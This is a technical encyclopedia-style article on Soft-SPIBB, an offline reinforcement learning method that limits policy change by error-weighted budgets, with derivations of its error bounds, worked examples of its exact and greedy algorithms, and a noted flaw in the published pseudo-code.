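# Soft-SPIBB: safe policy improvement with an error-weighted limit on policy change

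## Improving a policy from fixed data without doing worse than the old one

Soft-SPIBB (safe policy improvement with soft baseline bootstrapping) is a family of algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try anything out. The algorithms start from an existing way of acting, the baseline, and change it where the record supports a change. They limit how much the baseline may change in any one situation, and a change counts more toward that limit where data are scarce. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced the family in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, along with a proof that its output is unlikely to do much worse than the baseline. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*,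 Scholl (2021) showed that the proof needs an assumption that fails in general, and repaired part of the theory.

Industrial control is a typical application. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of gas turbines. A conventional controller already runs the machine, there may be no simulator of it, and a program that learned by trial and error could do damage before it learned anything useful. But the operator has a log of what the controller did and what followed. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions crop management and clinical tests, where it takes years to judge a treatment, so a bad update could stay in use for that long.

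### The decision process

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states s (for the turbine, coarse readings of load and temperature) and a finite set of actions a (say, four settings of the fuel flow). At each step the controller observes the state and takes an action. The process then yields a reward, perhaps the power produced minus a penalty for wear, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. R(s,a) is the average reward of action a in state s, and R_max is a bound on the size of any reward.

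A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The baseline policy π_b is the one in use when the data were collected, and the algorithms discussed here take its probabilities as given.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts for just under half as much as an immediate one. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from starting in s, taking action a first, and following π from then on. The two fit together:

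V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

Values are at most R_max/(1 − γ) in magnitude, which is twenty times the largest reward when γ = 0.95. V_max denotes a bound of this kind.

### Planning in an estimated model

If P and R were known, policy iteration could find the best policy by alternating two steps. The evaluation step computes Q^π for the current policy. The equations above give one linear equation per state-action pair, so a problem with 50 states and 4 actions has 200 equations in 200 unknowns. The improvement step builds a new policy that always takes the action with the highest Q^π in each state.

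This never makes the policy worse, by the policy improvement theorem. If a new policy π′ satisfies Σ_a π′(a|s) Q^π(s,a) ≥ V^π(s) in every state, then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state. That is, if following π′ for one step and then returning to π does at least as well as following π throughout, then so does following π′ permanently. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the loop reaches an optimal one after finitely many rounds.

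The turbine's operator does not know P or R but has a dataset D of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Let the count N(s,a) be the number of times action a appears in state s in D. The natural estimate of P(s′|s,a) is the observed frequency. For example, if the dataset contains four transitions from a pair (s,a) and three of them led to s′, the estimate is 0.75. The natural estimate of R(s,a) is the average of the rewards recorded for that pair. Together these estimates define another MDP, the estimated model M̂ (the maximum-likelihood MDP in the literature). The obvious plan is to run policy iteration on M̂ and use the resulting policy. Laroche and colleagues call this Basic RL and use it as a baseline.

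The policy improvement theorem holds for Basic RL only in the estimated model M̂. Each round yields a policy that is at least as good as the previous one in M̂, but not necessarily on the real turbine.

### Why the best policy in the model can be a bad one

Suppose that in some state the old controller nearly always chose the first fuel setting, which succeeds 60% of the time, and that the log holds a thousand such cases. The other three settings succeed 30% of the time, and the log holds one case of each, so the estimated success rate for each is either 0 or 1. The chance that at least one of the three has an estimate of 1 is 1 − 0.7³, about 66%. When that happens, the greedy step moves all the probability from a setting that succeeds 60% of the time to one that succeeds 30% of the time.

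Each individual estimate here is unbiased, averaging 0.3 over many datasets. The bias comes from taking the maximum, which selects whichever estimates are too high. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a case of the "optimizer's curse": at any fixed sample size, the estimated value of the best policy is too high on average, even when the method for evaluating a single policy is unbiased. Online learning tends to correct this error, because the program tries the overrated action and observes lower rewards than estimated. Online algorithms are even designed to inflate uncertain values to encourage such trials. A fixed dataset allows no such correction. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the same optimism then produces policies that choose actions poorly supported by the data and fail on deployment.

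Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, made the asymmetry between the two kinds of error precise. Suppose one picks the policy with the highest estimated value. Its shortfall from the true optimum is at most the sum of two terms:

- the minimum, over all policies, of how far a policy falls short of the best plus how much the estimate undervalues it;
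- the maximum, over all policies, of how much the estimate overvalues a policy.

The minimum is easy to keep small, since one good policy with a decent estimate is enough. The maximum is small only if no policy's value is greatly overestimated. More data from a good controller does not help much with this, because it makes the estimated value of the controller's own policy more precise but leaves the values of other policies as uncertain as before. Buckman and colleagues add that bad policies vastly outnumber good ones in most real tasks, so a policy chosen because its value was overestimated is probably bad. Their theorem does not depend on this argument about real tasks.

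Laroche and colleagues observed the effect in a small test where an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It chooses among four directions and moves in the chosen one 75% of the time. The baseline had a performance of 0.4, against 0.6 for the optimal policy. They repeated the cycle of generating a dataset, training and evaluating 100,000 times. Basic RL improved on the baseline on average, but its mean performance over the worst 1% of runs was very poor, sometimes even with very large datasets. They attribute this to actions the baseline takes so rarely that even a big dataset contains certain state-action pairs only once or twice. Training then relies on those few samples, however unrepresentative they are. A second experiment supports this explanation. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, so that no action was rare, Basic RL was safe with 100 or more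 trajectories.

### What counts as a safe improvement

A policy π is a safe policy improvement over π_b, with tolerance ζ and failure probability δ, if

Pr_D( V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −ζ for every state s ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The values are those of the real process, and the probability is over the datasets D that the baseline could have produced. Scholl uses this form. Suppose δ = 0.05 and we repeat the whole process many times, each time running the old controller, collecting a log and training a new policy. In the long run, at least 95% of the repetitions must produce a policy that is at most ζ worse than the old one from every starting state at once. Many papers use a weaker requirement that compares the two policies only from the initial state. Laroche and colleagues use it, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) does too.

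Because of the tolerance, a "safe improvement" may be slightly worse than the baseline, as Galesloot and colleagues state explicitly. The guarantee is also relative to the baseline. If the old controller occasionally overheats the turbine, a new one that matches it may do the same and still meet the definition. Returning π_b unchanged satisfies the definition trivially, so an algorithm is of interest only if it finds real gains while keeping within the limit.

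One could search directly for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over all the MDPs that are plausible given the data. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Basic RL is easier, and it is safe if every state-action pair has a high enough count, because M̂ is then accurate everywhere. Real logs rarely meet that condition, because a competent controller avoids some actions, which leaves them with low counts.

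### The hard cutoff of SPIBB

Laroche and colleagues designed SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) for logs in which only some state-action pairs have enough data. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline. The user picks a cutoff, N_∧, and the algorithm puts every pair with a count below it into a set B of uncertain pairs. It then runs policy iteration on the estimated model with an extra restriction on the pairs in B. This restriction has two versions.

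Π_b-SPIBB freezes the uncertain pairs:

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) whenever (s,a) is in B.

Whatever probability the baseline gave to the remaining actions in that state goes to the one among them with the highest estimated Q. Laroche and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is a safe improvement, with a tolerance that shrinks as the cutoff rises. Their proof bundles each well-recorded action with any uncertain actions that follow it, up to the next well-recorded choice, and treats the bundle as one long action. Every bundle starts from a pair with at least N_∧ records. Inside the bundle the new policy does what the baseline did, so the log shows how such stretches turn out, and errors about single rare pairs no longer matter separately. (This is also why the theory requires that π_b itself collected the data.)

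Π_≤b-SPIBB forbids only increases:

π(a|s) ≤ π_b(a|s) whenever (s,a) is in B.

To apply it, the algorithm goes through the actions in descending order of estimated Q. It gives each uncertain action its baseline probability, or whatever probability is left if that is less. The first action with enough data gets all the remaining probability.

Nadjahi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in their appendix. One state has four actions, and the first and fourth rarely appear in the log.

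| Action | Estimated Q | Baseline | In B? | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Basic RL would put all the probability on action 4, which has the highest estimated Q but little data. Both SPIBB rules leave action 4 at 0.2. Π_b-SPIBB also keeps action 1 at 0.1 and moves the 0.7 that the baseline gave to actions 2 and 3 onto action 3. Π_≤b-SPIBB also moves the 0.1 from action 1, which has the lowest estimated Q, to action 3, which ends up with 0.8. The average estimated Q, weighted by each policy's action probabilities, is 2.6 for the baseline, 3.0 for Π_b-SPIBB and 3.2 for Π_≤b-SPIBB.

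Π_≤b-SPIBB has no safety proof, because it can drop action 1 based on an estimate from very few cases, and action 1 may be the best of the four. In the grid experiment it still did better than Π_b-SPIBB, even in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues attribute part of this to the baseline, which tends to choose better-than-average actions, so an action it rarely takes is often worth dropping. When they collected the data with a random policy instead, the advantage disappeared and Π_b-SPIBB did slightly better.

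Both rules use a cutoff, and Nadjahi and colleagues object to it because a pair is open either to complete change or, under Π_b-SPIBB, to none. Their soft version instead gives every state a budget for graded changes. With N_∧ = 10, the value they chose for SPIBB in their own tests, neither rule can raise the probability of action 4 in the table above 0.2 if the action has nine records. If a tenth record leaves the estimates unchanged, Π_b-SPIBB raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and Π_≤b-SPIBB raises it to 1. The standard bounds on estimation error shrink as one over the square root of the count, so the tenth record lowers them by only about 5%. Once pairs reach the cutoff, the rules treat them all alike, so a pair with ten records is as free to change as one with ten thousand, although its error bound is more than thirty times as large.

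## The error function and the budget on policy change

In place of a cutoff, the soft rule uses an error function e(s,a), a number for each state-action pair that bounds how far off an estimate may be. Nadjahi and colleagues define two:

e_Q(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · log( 2|S||A| / δ ) )

e_P(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · log( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ ) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the logarithm is natural. e_Q is for the baseline's action values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of Q^π_b(s,a) is supposed to lie within e_Q(s,a)·V_max of the true value for every pair at once. e_P is for the transition probabilities. With the same probability, every pair should satisfy

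Σ_s′ |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| ≤ e_P(s,a),

where P̂ is the observed frequency. The sum on the left is the L1 distance between the true and estimated distributions over next states. It is 0 when they agree and 2 when they have no state in common.

### Where the two formulas come from

Both formulas rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its mean. Suppose the log holds N independent returns that followed action a in state s, each between −V_max and V_max. The chance that their average differs from Q^π_b(s,a) by more than t·V_max is at most 2·exp(−Nt²/2). This bound depends on N and t only through Nt², so at a fixed confidence level the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, which is why the formulas use the square root of the count. Halving the error takes four times as many records.

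The bound must hold for all |S||A| state-action pairs at once, because policy iteration compares them all. The proof therefore allows each pair a failure probability of δ/(|S||A|), so the chance that the bound fails for at least one pair is at most δ, by a union bound. Setting 2·exp(−Nt²/2) equal to δ/(|S||A|) and solving for t gives e_Q. The error grows slowly with the number of pairs because that number is inside a logarithm. With 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the error for a pair seen once is 2.72 if the bound has to hold only for that pair, and 4.24 if it has to hold for all 200. The derivation applies to averages of observed returns, and Scholl disputes that it also covers action values computed in the estimated model.

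e_P is larger because it has to control a whole distribution. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice their largest disagreement about the probability of any set of next states. So it is enough to bound the error for every such set, and |S| states have 2^|S| subsets. For one subset, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−Nt²/2) that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by t/2 or more. Two distributions always agree on the empty set and on the full set, which leaves a total of (2^|S| − 2)·exp(−Nt²/2). Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate this inequality from a 2003 report by Weissman and others.

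Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, combined it with a union bound over state-action pairs, and Nadjahi and colleagues took their e_P from that paper. Their 2019 formula has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm to allow for errors in the estimated rewards, which they bound with the same function, as e_P(s,a)·R_max. A narrower margin would be enough for rewards, since the mean reward of a pair is a single number. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which deals with tasks that have several reward signals, uses a separate error function for rewards, without the 2^|S| term.

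(Scholl's thesis and the later paper by Scholl and colleagues print the exponent in e_P as |A|. The subsets are sets of next states, so |S| is correct.)

For 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 1, the formulas come to

e_Q ≈ 3.46/√N and e_P ≈ 9.02/√N.

The term 2^50 accounts for 34.7 of the 40.6 inside e_P's square root (before the factor 2/N). A pair needs almost seven times as many records to reach a given level of e_P as to reach the same level of e_Q. The gap widens with the number of states, because e_P grows roughly as the square root of |S| while e_Q hardly changes. With 500 states, the constants are 4.07 for e_Q and 26.6 for e_P. Since an L1 distance can never exceed 2, e_P provides no information about a pair in the 50-state problem until the pair has 21 records.

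Scholl reports that the code released with the 2019 paper seems to use δ = 1. This choice is odd, since a bound that holds with probability at least 0 guarantees nothing. In that code, the error function only sets the relative weights of policy changes.

### The constraint

A policy π is constrained, for a given baseline π_b, error function e and budget ε, if in every state s

Σ_a e(s,a)·|π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

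Scholl and colleagues interpret the left side of the constraint as an L1 distance between the two policies, weighted by the error function. If every action in a state had the same error, the constraint would be an ordinary limit on the distance between π and π_b. When the errors differ, the policy can change the probabilities of well-recorded actions more than those of rare ones. Each state has its own budget, and any unused part cannot be transferred to another state.

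Multiplying error by change limits how far off the computed gain from one step of a new policy can be. The gain from following π instead of π_b for a single step in state s is Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))·Q^π_b(s,a), which an algorithm can only compute with estimated action values. If each estimate is off by at most e_Q(s,a)·V_max, the computed gain is off by at most the weighted sum above times V_max, which is at most ε·V_max. A large error on an action doesn't matter if the action's probability stays the same, because the error cancels out of the comparison, and a large change in probability matters little if the error is tiny.

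Probabilities in a state sum to 1, so any increase for one action means a decrease elsewhere. Moving probability m from action a₁ to action a₂ changes both terms by m and costs

m·(e(s,a₁) + e(s,a₂)).

How much of the budget a shift in probability uses thus depends on the records for both actions. Moving probability onto a rare action uses a lot of the budget, and taking the same amount away from it uses just as much. Restricting the removal makes sense if the rare action might be better than it looks, which was also why Π_≤b-SPIBB has no safety proof.

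The error-weighted policy change is always measured from the baseline π_b, so the budget does not reset with each round of policy iteration. The final policy must meet the same limit after dozens of rounds as after one.

### What a budget of 2 allows

Nadjahi and colleagues used ε = 2 in their main benchmark, which had 50 states and 4 actions. Suppose two actions in a state have the same number of records, and we want to move as much probability as possible from one to the other. The limit is m = ε/(2e), or 1/e when ε = 2:

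| Records for each action | e_Q | Most that can move under e_Q | e_P | Most that can move under e_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 0.29 | 9.02 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 2.85 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.35 | all | 0.90 | all |

"All" means the probability the baseline gave to the first action. The constraint stops having any effect once every action in the state has 12 records under e_Q, or 82 under e_P. Below those numbers, the allowance grows smoothly with the number of records instead of jumping at a hard cutoff. For example, going from nine records to ten under e_Q raises it from 0.87 to 0.91.

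A budget of 2 is generous, though. Suppose the turbine problem has 50 states and 4 actions, and that one state has a thousand records for a setting that succeeds 60% of the time and one lucky record for a setting that succeeds 30% of the time. Under e_Q, moving probability between these settings uses 0.11 + 3.46 = 3.57 of the budget per unit, so the soft rule can move 0.56, and the success rate in that state drops to about 43%. Under e_P it can move 0.21, and the rate drops to about 54%. Basic RL would drop to 30%, while both SPIBB rules with a cutoff of ten would stay at 60%. The soft rule can therefore be less cautious than the hard rule, because it allows small risks on rare actions that the hard rule rules out entirely. Lowering ε reduces these risks. With ε = 0.5 and e_Q, only 0.14 can move and the success rate stays near 56%.

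The theory gives no useful guarantee at ε = 2 either. The estimated one-step gain could then be off by 2·V_max, and no one-step change of policy could lose more than that anyway, because values lie between −V_max and V_max.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes ε as controlling a trade-off. A larger ε permits larger improvements in the estimated model but also a larger possible error. At ε = 0 the algorithm must return the baseline, so there is no error. Scholl notes that δ works similarly, since a smaller δ raises the errors and leaves less room for change.

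In fact, as far as the search for a policy is concerned, δ and ε are the same control. Both error functions have the form c/√N, where the constant c is the same for every pair. Dividing the constraint by c gives

Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| / √N(s,a) ≤ ε/c.

Only the ratio ε/c matters. In the 50-state problem, ε = 2 with e_P permits exactly the same policies as ε = 0.77 with e_Q. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.05 while using e_Q has the same effect as lowering ε from 2 to 1.63. So someone who tunes ε by experiment can ignore the question of which error function is right, and the 2^|S| term costs nothing. The choice matters for what one can prove about a given ε. (The equivalence breaks down for error functions that depend on more than the count, such as a later one that uses the variance of the returns.)

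### The hard cutoff as a special case

Nadjahi and colleagues point out that Π_b-SPIBB is the soft rule with a particular error function:

e(s,a) = ∞ if (s,a) is in B, and ε/2 otherwise,

where B is again the set of uncertain pairs. For a pair in B, any change at all would cost an infinite amount, so its probability has to stay at the baseline's value. For the remaining actions the constraint becomes

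(ε/2)·Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

which says that the L1 distance between two probability distributions is at most 2. That is always true, so these actions are free to change in any way. The result is exactly Π_b-SPIBB.

Π_≤b-SPIBB does not fit this scheme because it treats increases and decreases in probability differently, whereas the absolute value in the constraint weights them equally.

A pair that never appears in the log has N = 0 and hence an infinite error. Like the pairs in B, it keeps its baseline probability, whatever the budget. If the old controller tried a certain fuel setting 2% of the time in some state and the log contains no such case, the new controller will also try it 2% of the time. Setting the error to infinity is a sensible precaution, but error bounds do not require it. The true and estimated distributions can never be more than 2 apart, so 2 is a valid value of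 e_P for a pair without data, and Scholl uses it when analysing the theory. However, 2 is far too low for limiting policy change, because at ε = 2 nearly 90% of the probability could move from an action with a thousand records to one that nobody had ever tried.

### How the budget differs from a trust region

Limits on policy change are common in reinforcement learning. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the average divergence between the old and new policies at each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect with less computation by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. Conservative policy iteration, an older method, mixes a little of a new policy into the current one.

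None of these limits depends on how much data supports the change. If two states have the same baseline and the same estimated action values, a uniform limit on distance allows the same change in both, even if every action has 1,000 records in one state and 4 in the other. With e_Q as above and a tight budget of ε = 0.1, the soft rule can move a probability mass of 0.46 between two actions in the state with 1,000 records per action, and 0.03 in the other.

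TRPO and PPO are also designed for a different setting, in which they collect fresh data after each update and can correct a small step in a wrong direction. Nadjahi and colleagues consider applying such limits to a fixed dataset. A limit on the distance from the baseline has to be tight enough for the worst-recorded states, which makes it too conservative everywhere else. A limit on the distance from the latest policy only slows the change, because the sequence of updates can still end at the policy that Basic RL returns. They cite a 2019 result by Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin for this. Soft-SPIBB avoids both problems by limiting the distance from the baseline and varying that limit with the count.

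### From the 2018 workshop paper to the 2019 version

The idea first appeared in *Soft Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2018), presented at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in Lille in October 2018. That paper used the same weighted sum but wrote the limit as 2ε, so its ε corresponds to 2ε in the 2019 paper's notation. It justified its error function, e_Q, by a Monte Carlo estimate, which is the average of the observed returns. The 2019 paper instead states the bound for the estimated model's action values, the step that Scholl questions.

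The workshop paper claimed that the method was safe in practice but offered no safety theorem. It proposed four greedy algorithms. The simplest, Soft-SPIBB-max-Q, moves all the probability in a state to the action with the highest estimated value if the budget allows. Otherwise it scales down every part of the move by the same factor, so that the error-weighted change is exactly 2ε. This wastes budget when the highest-valued action has a large error, because the whole budget is used on a small shift towards it, although a second-best action with more data could have received much more probability. Soft-SPIBB-sort-Q moves probability between one pair of actions at a time, looking for the largest gain per unit of error. The other two algorithms are versions of these that subtract λ·e_Q(s,a), where λ is a parameter, from each estimated value before comparing actions. This makes rare actions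 less attractive, on the theory that there is usually a reason why a decent baseline avoids them.

Nadjahi and colleagues tested the four algorithms on the 5 × 5 grid from the SPIBB work, with δ = 1, λ = 1 and more than 8,000 runs per algorithm. At ε = 0.05 and with 10,000 trajectories, the soft algorithms beat both the baseline and Π_b-SPIBB by at least 20 points, on average and over the worst 1% of runs, on a task where reaching the goal is worth 100. This comparison favours the soft algorithms, because the cutoff corresponding to this ε was above 23,500 records, so Π_b-SPIBB copied the baseline. At ε = 2 the soft algorithms were still safe and did best on small datasets. On larger datasets Π_b-SPIBB overtook them, except for the λ version of sort-Q, which was at most a point behind over a short range of sizes and ahead elsewhere. The baseline was a slightly randomised optimal policy, so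 the actions it rarely took were bad, and any probability the soft rule moved onto them reduced performance.

At ε = 5 the soft algorithms were no longer safe, and max-Q behaved like Basic RL, because the budget no longer constrained changes among actions that appeared in the log. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 1, e_Q is 3.26 for a pair seen once. Moving all the probability from one such action to another is the largest change possible among visited pairs, and it would use 6.5 of the budget of 10.

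For the 2019 paper, the same three researchers rewrote the limit as ε, added e_P, and proved safety theorems for constrained policies. They dropped max-Q and both λ versions, kept Sort-Q but renamed it Approx-Soft-SPIBB, and added an algorithm that solves the constrained problem exactly.

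## Computing the new policy: a linear program and a greedy approximation

The budget settles which policies qualify as constrained. To find a good one among them, Nadjahi and colleagues run policy iteration on the estimated model M̂, as Basic RL does, and change only the improvement step. The loop starts with π⁽⁰⁾ = π_b and alternates two steps:

1. Evaluation. Compute the action values of the current policy π⁽ⁱ⁾ in M̂, written Q⁽ⁱ⁾(s,a).
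2. Improvement. In every state s, look for the probabilities π(a|s) that make Σ_a Q⁽ⁱ⁾(s,a)·π(a|s) as large as possible, on two conditions: they form a probability distribution, and they stay within the budget ε. The result is π⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾.

The loop ends when the action values stop changing.

Because every state has its own budget, the improvement step splits into one small problem per state, with one unknown per action. The benchmark with 50 states and 4 actions therefore has about 50 problems with four unknowns each. The states affect one another only through the action values. Nadjahi and colleagues give two ways to solve each problem. Exact-Soft-SPIBB finds the true maximum, and Approx-Soft-SPIBB approximates it with a few rounds of arithmetic.

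### Exact-Soft-SPIBB: removing the absolute values

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns under conditions that are themselves weighted sums, and standard software solves such programs. The quantity to maximise here already has that form, and so do the conditions for a probability distribution. The budget condition does not, because it contains the absolute values |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)|. Exact-Soft-SPIBB therefore adds one auxiliary unknown z(s,a) per action and replaces the budget condition with these:

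π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) ≤ z(s,a) for every action a

π_b(a|s) − π(a|s) ≤ z(s,a) for every action a

Σ_a e(s,a)·z(s,a) ≤ ε

The first two lines force z(s,a) to be at least as large as the change in probability, in whichever direction the change goes. If the z values fit within the budget, the actual changes must fit too. Conversely, any constrained policy satisfies all the conditions when z(s,a) equals the size of each change. The linear program therefore permits exactly the same policies as the original problem. (This works because the budget is an upper limit. Had the condition required a minimum amount of change, a solver could have met it by inflating z and leaving the policy alone.)

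With |A| actions, the linear program for one state has 2|A| unknowns and 2|A| + 1 budget constraints, plus the constraints that make the new policy a probability distribution. For four actions, that is eight unknowns and nine budget constraints.

Take again the state with four actions whose estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and whose baseline probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Let the errors be 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, and let ε be 0.4. With these errors, actions 2 and 3 have 25 times as many records as actions 1 and 4. The linear program returns the probabilities

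(0, 0, 0.65, 0.35),

with an average estimated value of 3.35, against 2.6 for the baseline. The changes are 0.1, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.15. Weighted by the errors they come to 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.40, which is the whole budget.

One can check that this is the maximum without running a solver. The only way to gain more is to move more probability to action 4. Each unit moved from action 3 adds 1 to the average value and uses 0.8 units of budget, because action 4 moves further from its baseline while action 3 moves back towards its own. This gains 1.25 per unit of budget, but freeing that budget means undoing another change, which loses more. Returning probability from action 4 to action 1 loses 1.5 in value per unit of budget freed, and the alternatives lose 1.67 or 2.5. Since the problem is linear, a policy that no small exchange can improve is the best one overall.

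The exact version also keeps the guarantees of ordinary policy iteration. The current policy is constrained, so the maximum in each state scores at least as well as the current probabilities, and by the policy improvement theorem the value in M̂ never falls. A linear program always has a solution at a corner of the permitted region, and each state's region has finitely many corners. If every corner is treated as an action, the procedure is ordinary policy iteration on an enlarged MDP. It therefore ends after finitely many rounds, at a policy with the highest value in M̂ among all constrained policies from every starting state.

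### Approx-Soft-SPIBB: moving probability from the worst actions

The greedy version takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the action that offers the most value per unit of error. It then charges the budget and goes on to the next-worst action. Scholl sets it out as pseudo-code. Call the action that loses probability the donor, a⁻, and the one that gains it the recipient, a⁺. In each state the steps are these:

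1. Set π equal to π_b, and set the remaining budget E equal to ε.
2. Go through the actions as donors, from the lowest estimated value to the highest.
3. Work out how much the donor may give: m⁻ = min{ π(a⁻|s), E / (2e(s,a⁻)) }. It cannot give more than it has, and its side of the transfer may use at most half of the remaining budget.
4. Rank the possible recipients by (Q(s,a) − Q(s,a⁻)) / e(s,a), with the highest score first.
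5. Go down this ranking. On reaching the donor itself, whose score is zero, stop and take the next donor, since everything further down has a lower value than the donor.
6. Work out how much the recipient may take: m⁺ = min{ m⁻, E / (2e(s,a⁺)) }.
7. If m⁺ is above zero, move that much probability from a⁻ to a⁺. Reduce E by m⁺·(e(s,a⁺) + e(s,a⁻)), reduce m⁻ by m⁺, and continue with the next recipient.

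Actions that never appear in the log need no special treatment, because their infinite error sets the limits in steps 3 and 6 to zero.

In the four-action example, three transfers take place:

| Donor | Recipient | Probability moved | Charge | Budget left | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.120 | 0.280 | (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.120 | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) |
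| 3 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.072 | 0.048 | (0, 0, 0.74, 0.26) |

For the first donor, action 3 scores (3 − 1)/0.2 = 10, ahead of action 2 with 5 and action 4 with 3. Action 4 has the highest value, but its error is five times that of action 3. After two transfers, the probabilities match those of Π_≤b-SPIBB. Both hard-cutoff rules forbid the third transfer because it raises the probability of a rare action.

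| Method | Probabilities | Average estimated Q | Error-weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 2.6 | 0 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | (0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2) | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| Π_≤b-SPIBB | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) | 3.2 | 0.28 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | (0, 0, 0.74, 0.26) | 3.26 | 0.328 |
| Exact-Soft-SPIBB | (0, 0, 0.65, 0.35) | 3.35 | 0.40 |
| Basic RL | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 4.0 | 1.04 |

The figures in the third column are only estimates, and the one for action 4 has little data behind it.

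### Where the greedy method loses value

The greedy answer falls short of the exact one because its last transfer is too small. The remaining budget of 0.12 is enough to move 0.15 of probability from action 3 to action 4 and reach the optimum, but the algorithm moves only 0.06.

Part of the shortfall comes from splitting the budget in half. Action 4 has an error of 1, so its half of 0.06 allows a transfer of only 0.06 of probability. Action 3's half would allow a transfer of 0.3, so most of that half goes unused. If the two actions could share the whole budget, each unit of probability transferred would use 1.2 units of it, and the transfer would be 0.10.

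The rest comes from double counting. Action 3 gained 0.5 in the earlier transfers, and the algorithm deducted that change from the budget. Taking some of it away again brings action 3 closer to its baseline probability, which lowers the true error-weighted change by 0.2 per unit, but the algorithm deducts another 0.2. The transfer therefore adds 0.8 per unit to the true change, not 1.2, and 0.12/0.8 gives the 0.15 of the exact solution. For the same reason, the final policy has 0.072 of its budget left, although E is 0.048. Counting each transfer separately can overstate the distance from the baseline but never understate it, so this error cannot push the policy past its limit.

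The order in which the greedy method takes probability from actions matters more when the budget is smaller. Suppose ε is 0.12 in the same example. The best policy within this budget moves 0.3 of probability from action 2 to action 3, both of which have plenty of data, and has an average value of 2.90. The greedy method starts with action 1 because it has the lowest value. That action is rarely recorded, so moving 0.06 of probability away from it uses 0.072 of the budget. The method uses the remaining 0.048 to move 0.12 from action 2 to action 3, and the resulting policy has an average value of 2.84.

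The ranking of recipients is also only roughly a ranking by gain per unit of budget, because it divides the gain by the recipient's error alone, while the budget used depends on the donor's error as well. For example, a recipient with a gain of 1 and an error of 0.2 scores 5, so it ranks above a recipient with a gain of 2 and an error of 0.5, which scores 4. But if the donor's error is 1, the first recipient yields a gain of 0.83 per unit of budget and the second yields 1.33.

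### A gap in the published pseudo-code

The limits in steps 3 and 6 are meant to keep every transfer within the budget. They work for a donor's first recipient because each side uses at most half of E. The pseudo-code in the 2019 paper has only one recipient per donor. Scholl added a loop over further recipients to bring it closer to the released code, but transfers to those recipients can exceed the budget. This is because step 3 computes m⁻ only once, from the budget before the first transfer. Later steps subtract what the donor has already given, but do not also reduce the limit to match the remaining budget.

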